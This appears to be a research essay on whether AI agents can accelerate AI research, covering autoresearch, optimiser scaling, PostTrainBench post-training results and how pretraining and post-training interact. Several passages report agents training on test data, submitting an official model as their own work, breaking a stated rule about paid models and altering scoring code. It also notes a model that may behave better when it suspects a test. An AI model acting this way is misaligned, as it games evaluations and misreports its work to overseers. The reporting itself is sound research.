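A speedrun takes little compute because the model is small, so its results matter to a laboratory only if they also hold for much larger models. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested this on a modest scale. He had written a program called autoresearch, in which an agent edits training code and runs a short experiment. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from the improved code.

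Karpathy ran the agent for two days on nanochat, his own code for training small language models. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells his account, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model and kept about 20. When he applied those changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent.

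Karpathy called the improvements additive, but the agent kept only changes that helped on top of those it had already accepted, which weakens this evidence, as it did in the speedrun. Schmid also notes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that this was not a controlled study. The result on the deeper model is more informative, because it suggests that at least some of the changes help beyond the smaller model, even in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. But all 20 changes were applied together and averaged about 0.6 per cent each, so a few could have been useless or harmful at the larger size.

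### Gains that grow with scale

The largest improvements behave quite differently from these small adjustments. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and fitted the same kind of curve to both:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the loss falls, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. At equal loss, the Transformer's compute advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 1.9.

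Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x. Extrapolating the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute typical of notable models in 2023, implies a 352x gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. Dividing compute better between model size and data contributes another 3.7x at that scale. All the improvements the researchers treat as independent of scale contribute only 2.6x combined.

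These are long extrapolations. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure assumes tens of thousands of times as much compute as that model used. The three gains multiply to about 3,400x, but changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is much better supported than any of these totals.

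If that claim is right, progress in algorithms and growth in compute don't simply multiply, because some of the apparent progress from new discoveries comes from one old discovery that helps more as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same possibility and adds that better data may explain much of the rest. Agents that test ideas on small models could then overlook the most valuable ideas, which may help only slightly or even hurt performance at that size.

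Other gains may shrink at larger scale. Forethought cites work suggesting that filtering the training text helps small models but stops helping with enough compute. Patel and Han suggest this is because a small model has little capacity and must reserve it for good text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. In contrast, Forethought cites evidence that the benefit grows with scale for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues had assigned these models a constant gain of 2x.

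### Does Muon's advantage last?

Muon is the best evidence that a speedrun idea can matter at the frontier. A contributor introduced it in the third record, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. It changes how a model learns from each batch of text, a step in every training run. By contrast, freezing part of the network just before the loss reaches 3.28 is useful only when a run has a fixed target loss.

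Estimates of Muon's benefit vary because researchers compare it with different versions of AdamW, the standard optimiser. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Muon gave a 1.3x speedup in the original speedrun, while Kimi's developers reported 2x. The paper points out that Kimi's comparison used a notably low learning rate for AdamW, which made Muon look better. SOAP, a rival optimiser, achieved a 1.2x to 1.3x speedup over a well-tuned AdamW, slightly less than the 1.4x its inventors had claimed.

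Whether the advantage shrinks as models grow is harder to settle. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares the optimisers at three sizes:

| Parameters | Muon's loss below AdamW's | SOAP's loss below AdamW's | Time per step, Muon / AdamW | Time per step, SOAP / AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.057 | 0.065 | 1.16 | 1.72 |
| 350 million | 0.042 | 0.057 | 1.15 | 1.78 |
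| 760 million | 0.041 | 0.056 | 1.15 | 2.31 |

Muon's lead in loss narrows and then holds steady. The saving in compute need not shrink, because each further cut in loss takes more compute as the loss falls. If the loss can't go below 1.9, the floor Gundlach and colleagues used for a different dataset, Muon removes about 4 per cent of the loss above that floor at all three sizes.

Slower steps can cancel the gain, however. At 760 million parameters, SOAP reaches the lowest loss, but its steps take more than twice as long as AdamW's. Muon's steps take 15 per cent longer, so it needs about 13 per cent fewer steps to match AdamW's total training time. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent less text than AdamW to reach the same loss on models of up to 4 billion parameters. With steps as slow as those in the table, most of that benefit would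 disappear. Muon did save time in that paper's set-up, so its value depends partly on the software used to run it.

Poor tuning can also make an optimiser's advantage seem to shrink as models get larger. Researchers usually choose settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains from optimisers like Muon and SOAP stay consistent if researchers adjust the settings correctly for each model size.

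In the largest of these tests, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), researchers at Nvidia trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The newer optimisers, Muon and SOAP, consistently outperformed AdamW. They also stayed stable when the model processed up to 100 million tokens per step, while AdamW's results deteriorated. Larger steps let a laboratory spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, a benefit that a contest on eight chips would not measure.

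## How well do AI agents carry out post-training, and do its improvements add up?

Post-training has to give a model many different abilities, so no single number measures its success the way loss does for pretraining. Anyone who tests agents on post-training must therefore choose which abilities to score.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on seven benchmarks, one at a time. The agent receives a base model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours with one H100 chip. It has internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested method. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model. A second AI agent then checks the code for signs of forbidden data or models. If it finds any, the run gets the base model's original score.

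The base models are Google's Gemma-3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and pairing each of the four with each benchmark gives 28 tasks. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent gathered about 200,000 coding examples and filtered out any that resembled the test, but training on them timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the set to 20,000 and added a missing configuration file, and the trained model scored 28.7 per cent. A final run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 per cent, with 40 minutes left.

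### Where the points come from

The overall score is a weighted average, in which each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the version that the base model's developer post-trained and released. With these weights, closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points to the overall score, whether that gap is 28 points or 84.

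Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the March 2026 results. The table gives percentages averaged over the four base models. "Few-shot" means the base model saw worked examples in a plain prompt, without the chat format that the other tests use.

| Benchmark | Weight | Base model | Base model, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
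| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Overall | 1 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

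The agent closed 36 per cent of the overall gap. About 60 per cent of its gain came from two benchmarks, one of science questions and one of function calling, where the model must write a correctly formatted command for another program. On the science questions, the models it trained did about as well as random guessing, which would score 25 per cent. The base models had scored far below that because they often answered in the wrong format.

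Opus 4.6 beat few-shot prompting by 5.1 points, but the whole lead came from the function-calling benchmark. On the other six benchmarks together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than putting a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think matching the official models will probably require reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's outputs or entirely new methods.

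### An uneven contest

On a few tasks, models post-trained by agents outscored the developers' official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's official version. An agent-trained version of SmolLM3-3B reached 91 per cent on the same benchmark, while the official version scored 84 per cent, even though Hugging Face had trained it to use tools.

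Each side had advantages in this comparison. Official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours and a team of experts. But Google wanted one model that could hold a conversation, reason, work in many languages and behave safely, while the agent only had to improve function calling. The agent could also check its benchmark score any number of times and submit its best version. The 89 per cent was unusually high for this agent, which averaged 31 per cent on function calling. It often trained on test data for that task, and the resulting penalties probably explain part of the low average.

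The agents also produced a separate model for each benchmark, and Rank and colleagues scored each model only on that benchmark. A model that learns function calling may lose some of its maths ability, so the results don't show whether one model could keep all seven improvements, which a company would need for a general assistant.

Cheating could bias the scores in either direction, because it lowers an agent's score when the judge catches it and raises the score when the judge doesn't. In an audit of the newer runs, the judge raised 23 flags across five agents. Some agents had trained on test questions or on lightly disguised copies, and one had submitted an official model as its own work. Another noted that it must not use a paid model to generate training data, then did so more than four hours later, after several failures. Opus 4.6 had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1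 Pro, which came second overall, had none.

### Newer agents

Scores rose quickly at first, from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 about six months later. A better workflow has since added a little more. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents procedures based on how people train models. The agent must plan each round, check its data against the benchmark's real format, use one fixed training library, inspect a sample of the results and keep a log. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6 per cent.

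Rank and colleagues had measured only 20.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 with the ordinary workflow. The two measurements of the same model differ by almost as much as the new workflow added. Still, the new workflow helped in all three combinations of model and software that Yu and colleagues tried.

Newer models aren't always more reliable at post-training. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 post-train Qwen3-1.7B. Its best coding run scored 54.3 per cent, compared with Opus 4.6's average of 32.0 per cent, but one of its school-maths runs ended at 2 per cent. Some of its runs also involved contaminated data or changes to the scoring code. These were only six preliminary runs, but such problems led the researchers to use Opus 4.6 for their main experiments instead of three newer Claude models.

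The latest evidence comes from RSI Bench, a broader benchmark released in December 2026 with 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). The agent starts each task from a working baseline, and its score is the share of the gap to the theoretical best that it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7 per cent, up from 24.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra about a month earlier. Yi and Gosai report real progress on post-training and infrastructure, but no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on the pretraining tasks.

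That contrast may partly reflect the scoring. For some tasks, the theoretical best is a loss of zero, which no language model can reach on ordinary text. On the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, doubling the training compute lowers a loss of 3.28 by about 0.09. If RSI Bench scores its pretraining tasks this way, a discovery that halved the compute needed for pretraining could close less than 3 per cent of the gap to zero. The low scores therefore don't prove that agents are much worse at pretraining research than at post-training.

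### Agents keep to their first plan

An agent can score low because it carries out a good plan badly or because it sticks to a bad one. To separate these causes, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench tasks. They define an agent's strategy as its training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages. Execution covers everything else, such as settings, formatting and repairs.

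Agents usually trained a model several times within one attempt, but they changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1 per cent). They changed the data source in 38 of those cases, the algorithm in 35 and the sequence of stages in one.

The initial strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Where the researchers could identify it, agents using Claude Code began by retraining all of the model's parameters in 72 per cent of attempts, while agents using OpenAI's Codex software began by training only a small set of parameters in 90 per cent. Even in competition maths, where final scores stayed close to zero, neither group changed strategy in more than 11 per cent of pairs.

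Lim and colleagues conclude that agents execute their plans reliably. That seems too generous for the whole sample, since the agent never started training in a third of the attempts. But it fits their experiment with Opus 4.6, in which better support greatly improved execution. They gave the agent a journal for its results, a library of advice from open-source training projects and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. With this support, the agent closed 75.1 per cent of the gap to the official model across school maths, coding and competition maths, up from 48.6 per cent.

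However, the main agent barely changed its strategy. The researchers examined one attempt per benchmark, and in these the agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. In the coding attempt, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews. The main agent wrote code for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of its original approach.

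Lim and colleagues then restarted three finished attempts from the middle, each in two versions. They asked the agent to reconsider its strategy in one version and told it to switch to a particular method based on reinforcement learning in the other. Both versions had as much time left as the original attempt had at that point.

| After the restart point | School maths | Coding | Competition maths |
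|---|---|---|---|
| Original attempt | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told which method to try | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The maths scores in the middle row are only roughly comparable with the others, because the school maths score comes from a smaller sample and the competition maths score from a stricter test. But in all three cases, the agent stuck with its existing approach when asked to reconsider. When told what to try, it implemented the new method competently and gained up to 17.44 points.

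The human instruction improved two poor attempts but raised only one of them to the average for its task. The original school-maths attempt had the journal, library and second agent, and other attempts with the same support averaged 77.3 per cent. The coding average was 62.8 per cent. The researchers also chose the restart points and new methods after seeing the complete attempts, and they tried each switch only once.

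Still, the evidence suggests that agents improve individual steps more readily than they redesign the sequence of steps. If the best improvements require a new sequence, this limits how far AI can speed up post-training. Human guidance need not take much time, since a single instruction was enough here, but someone had to know which method to suggest. A company with many agents could spend most of its human effort on such decisions.

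### Improvements that need one another

Both projects that gave agents extra support also removed each part of it in turn, which gives some evidence on how improvements to the post-training process combine. If the parts worked independently, the losses from removing each one would add up to the gain from using them all together.

| Support | Number of parts | Gain from the whole set | Sum of losses from removing each part alone |
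|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' workflow, on Qwen3-4B | 4 | 5.9 points | 33.0 points |
| Lim and colleagues' support, on Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 15.2 points | 20.9 points |

In both cases the losses add up to more than the gain, and for Yu and colleagues' workflow their total is more than five times the gain. The parts seem to depend on one another, like the Transformer features that Gundlach and colleagues removed.

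An incomplete workflow could be worse than none. GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 per cent on Qwen3-4B with its ordinary tools and 32.6 per cent with the full workflow. It scored 20.2 per cent when the training procedures were removed, and about 24 per cent when either the evaluation procedures or the logging and planning procedures were removed. It kept at least some of the gain only when the data procedures were removed.

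The agents' failed commands help explain why. Removing the training procedures hardly changed how often training commands failed, but it raised the failure rate for evaluation commands from 7.6 to 12.0 per cent. Those procedures had standardised where the agent saved its finished models, and without them the evaluation step sometimes received the wrong files or couldn't find the ones it needed. Removing logging and planning raised the rate more, to 19.6 per cent, because the agent lost track of which model to test and which earlier repairs to reuse.

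Noise could account for some of these differences. Repeated PostTrainBench runs with the same agent had standard deviations of about 1 to 5 points, even when scores were averaged over all four base models. A loss of 3.5 points on one base model is therefore weak evidence. The 12.4-point loss from removing the training procedures is less likely to be noise.

How much an agent's software helps can also depend on its model. Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max in two programs that let it edit files and run commands. It scored 19.7 per cent in OpenAI's program and 7.7 per cent in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 per cent in both OpenCode and Anthropic's program. Testing with only one of these models would give a misleading estimate of how much better software helps.

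### Training steps in sequence

Applying a second, more advanced training method to a model evidently doesn't guarantee a better result. Agents in PostTrainBench relied almost entirely on fine-tuning with examples. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, yet Sonnet scored only 16.4 per cent overall.

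It helps to fine-tune first because reinforcement learning can strengthen correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them in a form that the scoring program can read. In the school-maths attempt that Lim and colleagues restarted, one round of fine-tuning had already taught the model the right format. Switching to reinforcement learning after that round helped much more than five further rounds of fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the early fine-tuning had prepared the model for the switch, which would mean that the value of reinforcement learning depended on the earlier step.

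The right sequence of training steps also depends on the base model. For competition maths, a human reviewer approved a plan to fine-tune the model briefly and then use reinforcement learning. The agent skipped the fine-tuning because it found that the model could already produce the required format. The scores peaked early, and most later training runs scored zero. The researchers made no matching attempt that included fine-tuning, so these results don't show whether skipping it was a mistake.

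Some agents followed fine-tuning with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one creative-writing attempt, this roughly doubled the model's score, from about 8 to 16.7 per cent. In another, the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers in its training data rose from 71.3 to 72.7 per cent, but its score on a separate measure of writing fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Judged by preference accuracy alone, the second attempt would have looked like an improvement.

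None of these cases gives an interaction ratio, because none compares each method alone with the two together. None compares the two possible orders of applying the methods either.

### Converting scores into compute

Benchmark points are also awkward to combine, since a score cannot exceed 100 and a gain from 80 to 90 may be much harder than one from 20 to 30. Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring a post-training enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 improves the score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would.

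Yu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the new workflow's compute-equivalent gain. With its ordinary tools in Codex, GPT-5.4 brought Qwen3-1.7B to a score of 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-4B to 27.1 per cent. With the new workflow, it brought the smaller model to 25.7 per cent, which closed 86 per cent of the gap between the two models. If both models were pretrained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 2.4 times as much pretraining compute. If scores also rise by the same amount with each doubling of compute, the workflow's compute-equivalent gain is about 2.1.

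That number is fragile, because the same calculation gives no sensible answer when GPT-5.4 used OpenCode with its ordinary tools. In that case the smaller model ended up scoring higher, at 20.0 per cent against 17.0. The unit also works only if post-training helps small and large base models in a consistent way.

Even with reliable figures for each enhancement, a forecaster would have to guess how the gains combine. Two enhancements that each have a compute-equivalent gain of 2 might give little more than 2 together if both mainly teach the model to format its answers, but more than 4 if one prepares the model for the other. Forecasts of post-training progress have therefore had to assume some level of "composability", and when there are several enhancements, that assumption can matter more than any single measurement.

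## Does a better pretrained model stay better after post-training?

A pretraining speedup has its full value only if the benefit survives post-training. Pachocki's claim that other methods mostly harness the intelligence from pretraining implies that it usually does. Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, summarises the case for loss: it covers a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do. Companies can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, which may help them anticipate abilities that nobody has tested yet.

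Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
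| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only comparisons within a company make sense. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on how low a model's loss could go would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

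These figures rule out the idea that loss alone determines capability. Pachocki's argument doesn't need that idea, since a company can harness the same base model well or badly. The figures are also weak evidence on whether a better base model stays better. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 keeps the base model's loss roughly fixed and changes the post-training. To see how the two stages combine, one would need a better base model with each kind of post-training, and the table supplies only three of the four combinations:

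| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | no model |

ECI scores rise by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of effective compute, so if two gains multiply effective compute, their point increases should add. If they do, the missing model would score about 159. A lower score would mean that the gains overlap, and a higher score would mean that reasoning training works better on a better base model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.5 has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. But GPT-5.5 also had newer post-training than o3, so its score couldn't show how the gains combine.

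In a larger sample, pretraining accounts for about half the improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date. The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. The 95 per cent interval for that share is 35 to 75 per cent, and the result was similar for web text, code and other material.

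So base models with lower loss tend to become better finished models, even among models of the same age. But the formula adds the two effects, so it assumes rather than tests how they interact. The release date is also a proxy for everything else that improved over time, which could include changes to pretraining data that prepare a model for reinforcement learning without lowering its loss.

### Gains that reinforce each other

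Controlled experiments can vary pretraining and post-training separately. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text. For the other three, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers, mostly in maths, code and science. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions with worked answers, using either large collections of mixed quality or a small one of high quality. The table gives average scores across maths, science, coding and instruction-following tests.

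| | Mixed-quality fine-tuning data | High-quality fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data in pretraining | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| Reasoning data in pretraining | 31.4 | 45.0 |

The 25.0 is calculated from the paper's averages. From that baseline, reasoning data in pretraining adds 6.4 points and better fine-tuning data adds 4.9. Together they add 20 points, compared with about 11 if the two improvements were independent. Repetition does not seem to explain the extra gain. Two of the three reasoning models had already been trained on the high-quality collection in pretraining, but the third had not, and it still gained 13.9 points from the better fine-tuning data.

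Akter and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the baseline and to the strongest of the other models. The baseline reached 37.9 per cent and the reasoning model 56.7. They conclude that the early advantage grows at every stage, but they also changed the tests between stages. Four of the tests appear both before and after post-training, and these give a mixed picture:

| Tests | Lead before post-training | Lead after reinforcement learning |
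|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K and MATH-500) | 25 points | 12 points |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) | 7 points | 26 points |

The lead in maths halved partly because the reasoning model already averaged 90 per cent, which left little room for improvement. On the knowledge tests, the baseline's score fell from 47 to 39 per cent during post-training. Some of these changes may come from the prompts, since the base models' prompts included worked examples on all four tests.

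A later stage of training sometimes achieves nothing without the right pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. In one experiment, the models trained on problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems in another. If the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on 20-step problems. Whether an improvement to reinforcement learning helped a great deal in that setting or not at all would therefore depend on the base model.

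### Gains that overlap

The gains from pretraining and post-training overlap when both stages teach the same skill. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems of two to ten steps and then applied reinforcement learning. On problems in that range, the model became more likely to answer correctly at the first attempt, but no more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. It had only become more consistent on problems it could already solve. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 steps, did extend what the model could solve, raising success within 128 attempts by up to 42 per cent.

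Consistency is useful because a model's first attempt matters to users. But if a laboratory improves pretraining on the same problems that its reinforcement learning covers, the combined gain will probably be smaller than the separate results suggest.

Later training can also make up for a weaker base model. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that Alibaba's Qwen models respond far better to reinforcement learning than Meta's Llama models. They also cite other work in which researchers first gave Llama models some mid-training, which continues pretraining on text closer to the later tasks. After reinforcement learning, these Llama models performed about as well as Qwen.

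Mid-training also helped in their own experiments, where mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems with the same total compute. Spending 20 per cent of the compute on reinforcement learning gave the best first attempts on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, but a much larger share worked best on the hardest problems.

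Akter and colleagues found that catching up was harder. The baseline scored 34.0 per cent after they doubled its fine-tuning data, while models with reasoning data in pretraining scored between 37.3 and 51.0 per cent. The test was limited, however, because those models' pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, probably far more than the baseline received even after the doubling.

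### When more pretraining does harm

A base model can even improve while the finished model gets worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at several points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on school science questions. Overall, the extra pretraining lowered the finished model's performance to that of the copy from 1.5 trillion tokens.

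Suppose a new method makes pretraining 1.3 times as efficient. A laboratory could then train this model on 3 trillion tokens with the compute previously needed for 2.3 trillion. The pretraining loss would fall as expected, but after post-training the model would be a worse assistant than if it had been pretrained on only 2.3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to the model's parameters becoming more fragile as pretraining continues. They pretrained much smaller models on different amounts of text and added the same amount of random noise to each. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the noise did. Early in training, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more pretraining still helps. Later, the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and this happens sooner if fine-tuning changes the parameters a lot. Changing them less can prevent the damage,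 but then the model learns less of the new task.

The harm does not appear in every case. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, its score on the image task kept rising with more pretraining, although some of its other abilities suffered. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have reached the point where the harm begins. Companies do train small models for a very long time. Meta, for example, pretrained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Springer and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work.

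### Equal loss, unequal models

Whether a model reaches the same loss with less compute is a reasonable first check on a pretraining speedup, since lower loss often goes with better results later. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) cites earlier work that found this pattern in machine translation.

But loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss with different strengths. If text about one unfamiliar subject makes up 0.1 per cent of the test sample, a model whose loss on that text is higher by 1 has an average loss only 0.001 higher, compared with a difference of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, that kind of gap on an unfamiliar subject determined whether reinforcement learning worked at all.

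Ability tests on base models can miss such differences too, so a developer who relies on them may discard useful data. Akter and colleagues added their high-quality collection to the pretraining data of a model that already had plenty of reasoning data. Its average score before post-training stayed at 64.1 per cent. After the same fine-tuning, the version with the extra data scored 51.0 per cent and the version without it scored 46.7 per cent.

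Training settings affect how easily a model learns later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. The researchers pretrained nine models of about a billion parameters, with three levels of weight decay and three learning rates, and fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. At every learning rate, more weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning. The model that did best in pretraining was not always the best afterwards.

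Model size also matters, because a lab can reach the same loss with a large model or with a smaller one trained on more text. If Springer and colleagues are right that training on more text makes a model more fragile, the smaller model may lose more of its ability in fine-tuning.

A good model can also have a high loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. More realistically, Kaplan lists changes that could raise loss without hurting the model after reinforcement learning, such as a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining or an additional training objective. Mowshowitz adds that differences in data and in the software that splits text into tokens make losses hard to compare between families of models.

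The size of a speedup therefore depends on whether it is measured before or after post-training. Suppose a new pretraining recipe reaches the old loss with half the compute, a speedup of 2. After post-training, the model is only as good as one the old recipe could have produced with 70 per cent of the original compute, so the speedup measured on the finished model is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. If the new recipe made the model easier to tune, the figure could instead be above 2.

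Neither effect shows up in the NanoGPT speedrun, because each run ends when the model reaches a fixed loss. An agent working on the speedrun has no reason to reject a change that makes post-training harder, or to keep one that helps only after pretraining.

### From small models to large ones

Most of the controlled experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones. At that size, researchers can pretrain several versions from scratch and know what data each was trained on. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the stages interact, and often of why, but they don't show how large the effect is at the frontier. Even its direction may differ there, as the contrast between the two OLMo models suggests.

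Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic models are especially unlike commercial ones. A model trained on much of the web has had at least a little exposure to most common subjects, so a lack of early exposure may matter mainly in specialised fields. Akter and colleagues' post-training was also modest, with one pass through a single dataset for reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic, according to 机器之心, runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments. Post-training on that scale might build on the differences between base models or erase them.

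Evidence from large models has the opposite weakness, since many things change at once. Kaplan expects a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. That would work only if reinforcement learning can replace some pretraining. If it can, a pretraining speedup would be less valuable to a company that already does a lot of reinforcement learning.

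Kaplan is less confident that such a replacement would be safe. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that had entered post-training at about the same time, and those with larger, stronger base models behaved better. On a scale where lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalizing better from alignment training. If so, better pretraining would make post-training more effective. However, Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, and it may have behaved well partly for that reason.

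## Does evaluation hold back the other stages?

Researchers can improve pretraining without changing post-training, but they need evaluation to improve either. They measure the result of every trial run to decide whether to keep the change. In every stage, slow tests therefore lengthen experiments, and unreliable tests can lead researchers to keep useless changes.

Amdahl's law applies to each experiment as well as to the whole project. If a trial model takes ten hours to train and two to test, making the training ten times as fast makes the experiment only four times as fast.

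Evaluation holds back pretraining least, because measuring loss takes only one pass over a sample of text. Evaluating a model after post-training takes much longer, because the model has to answer questions or carry out whole tasks.

### Tests between experiments

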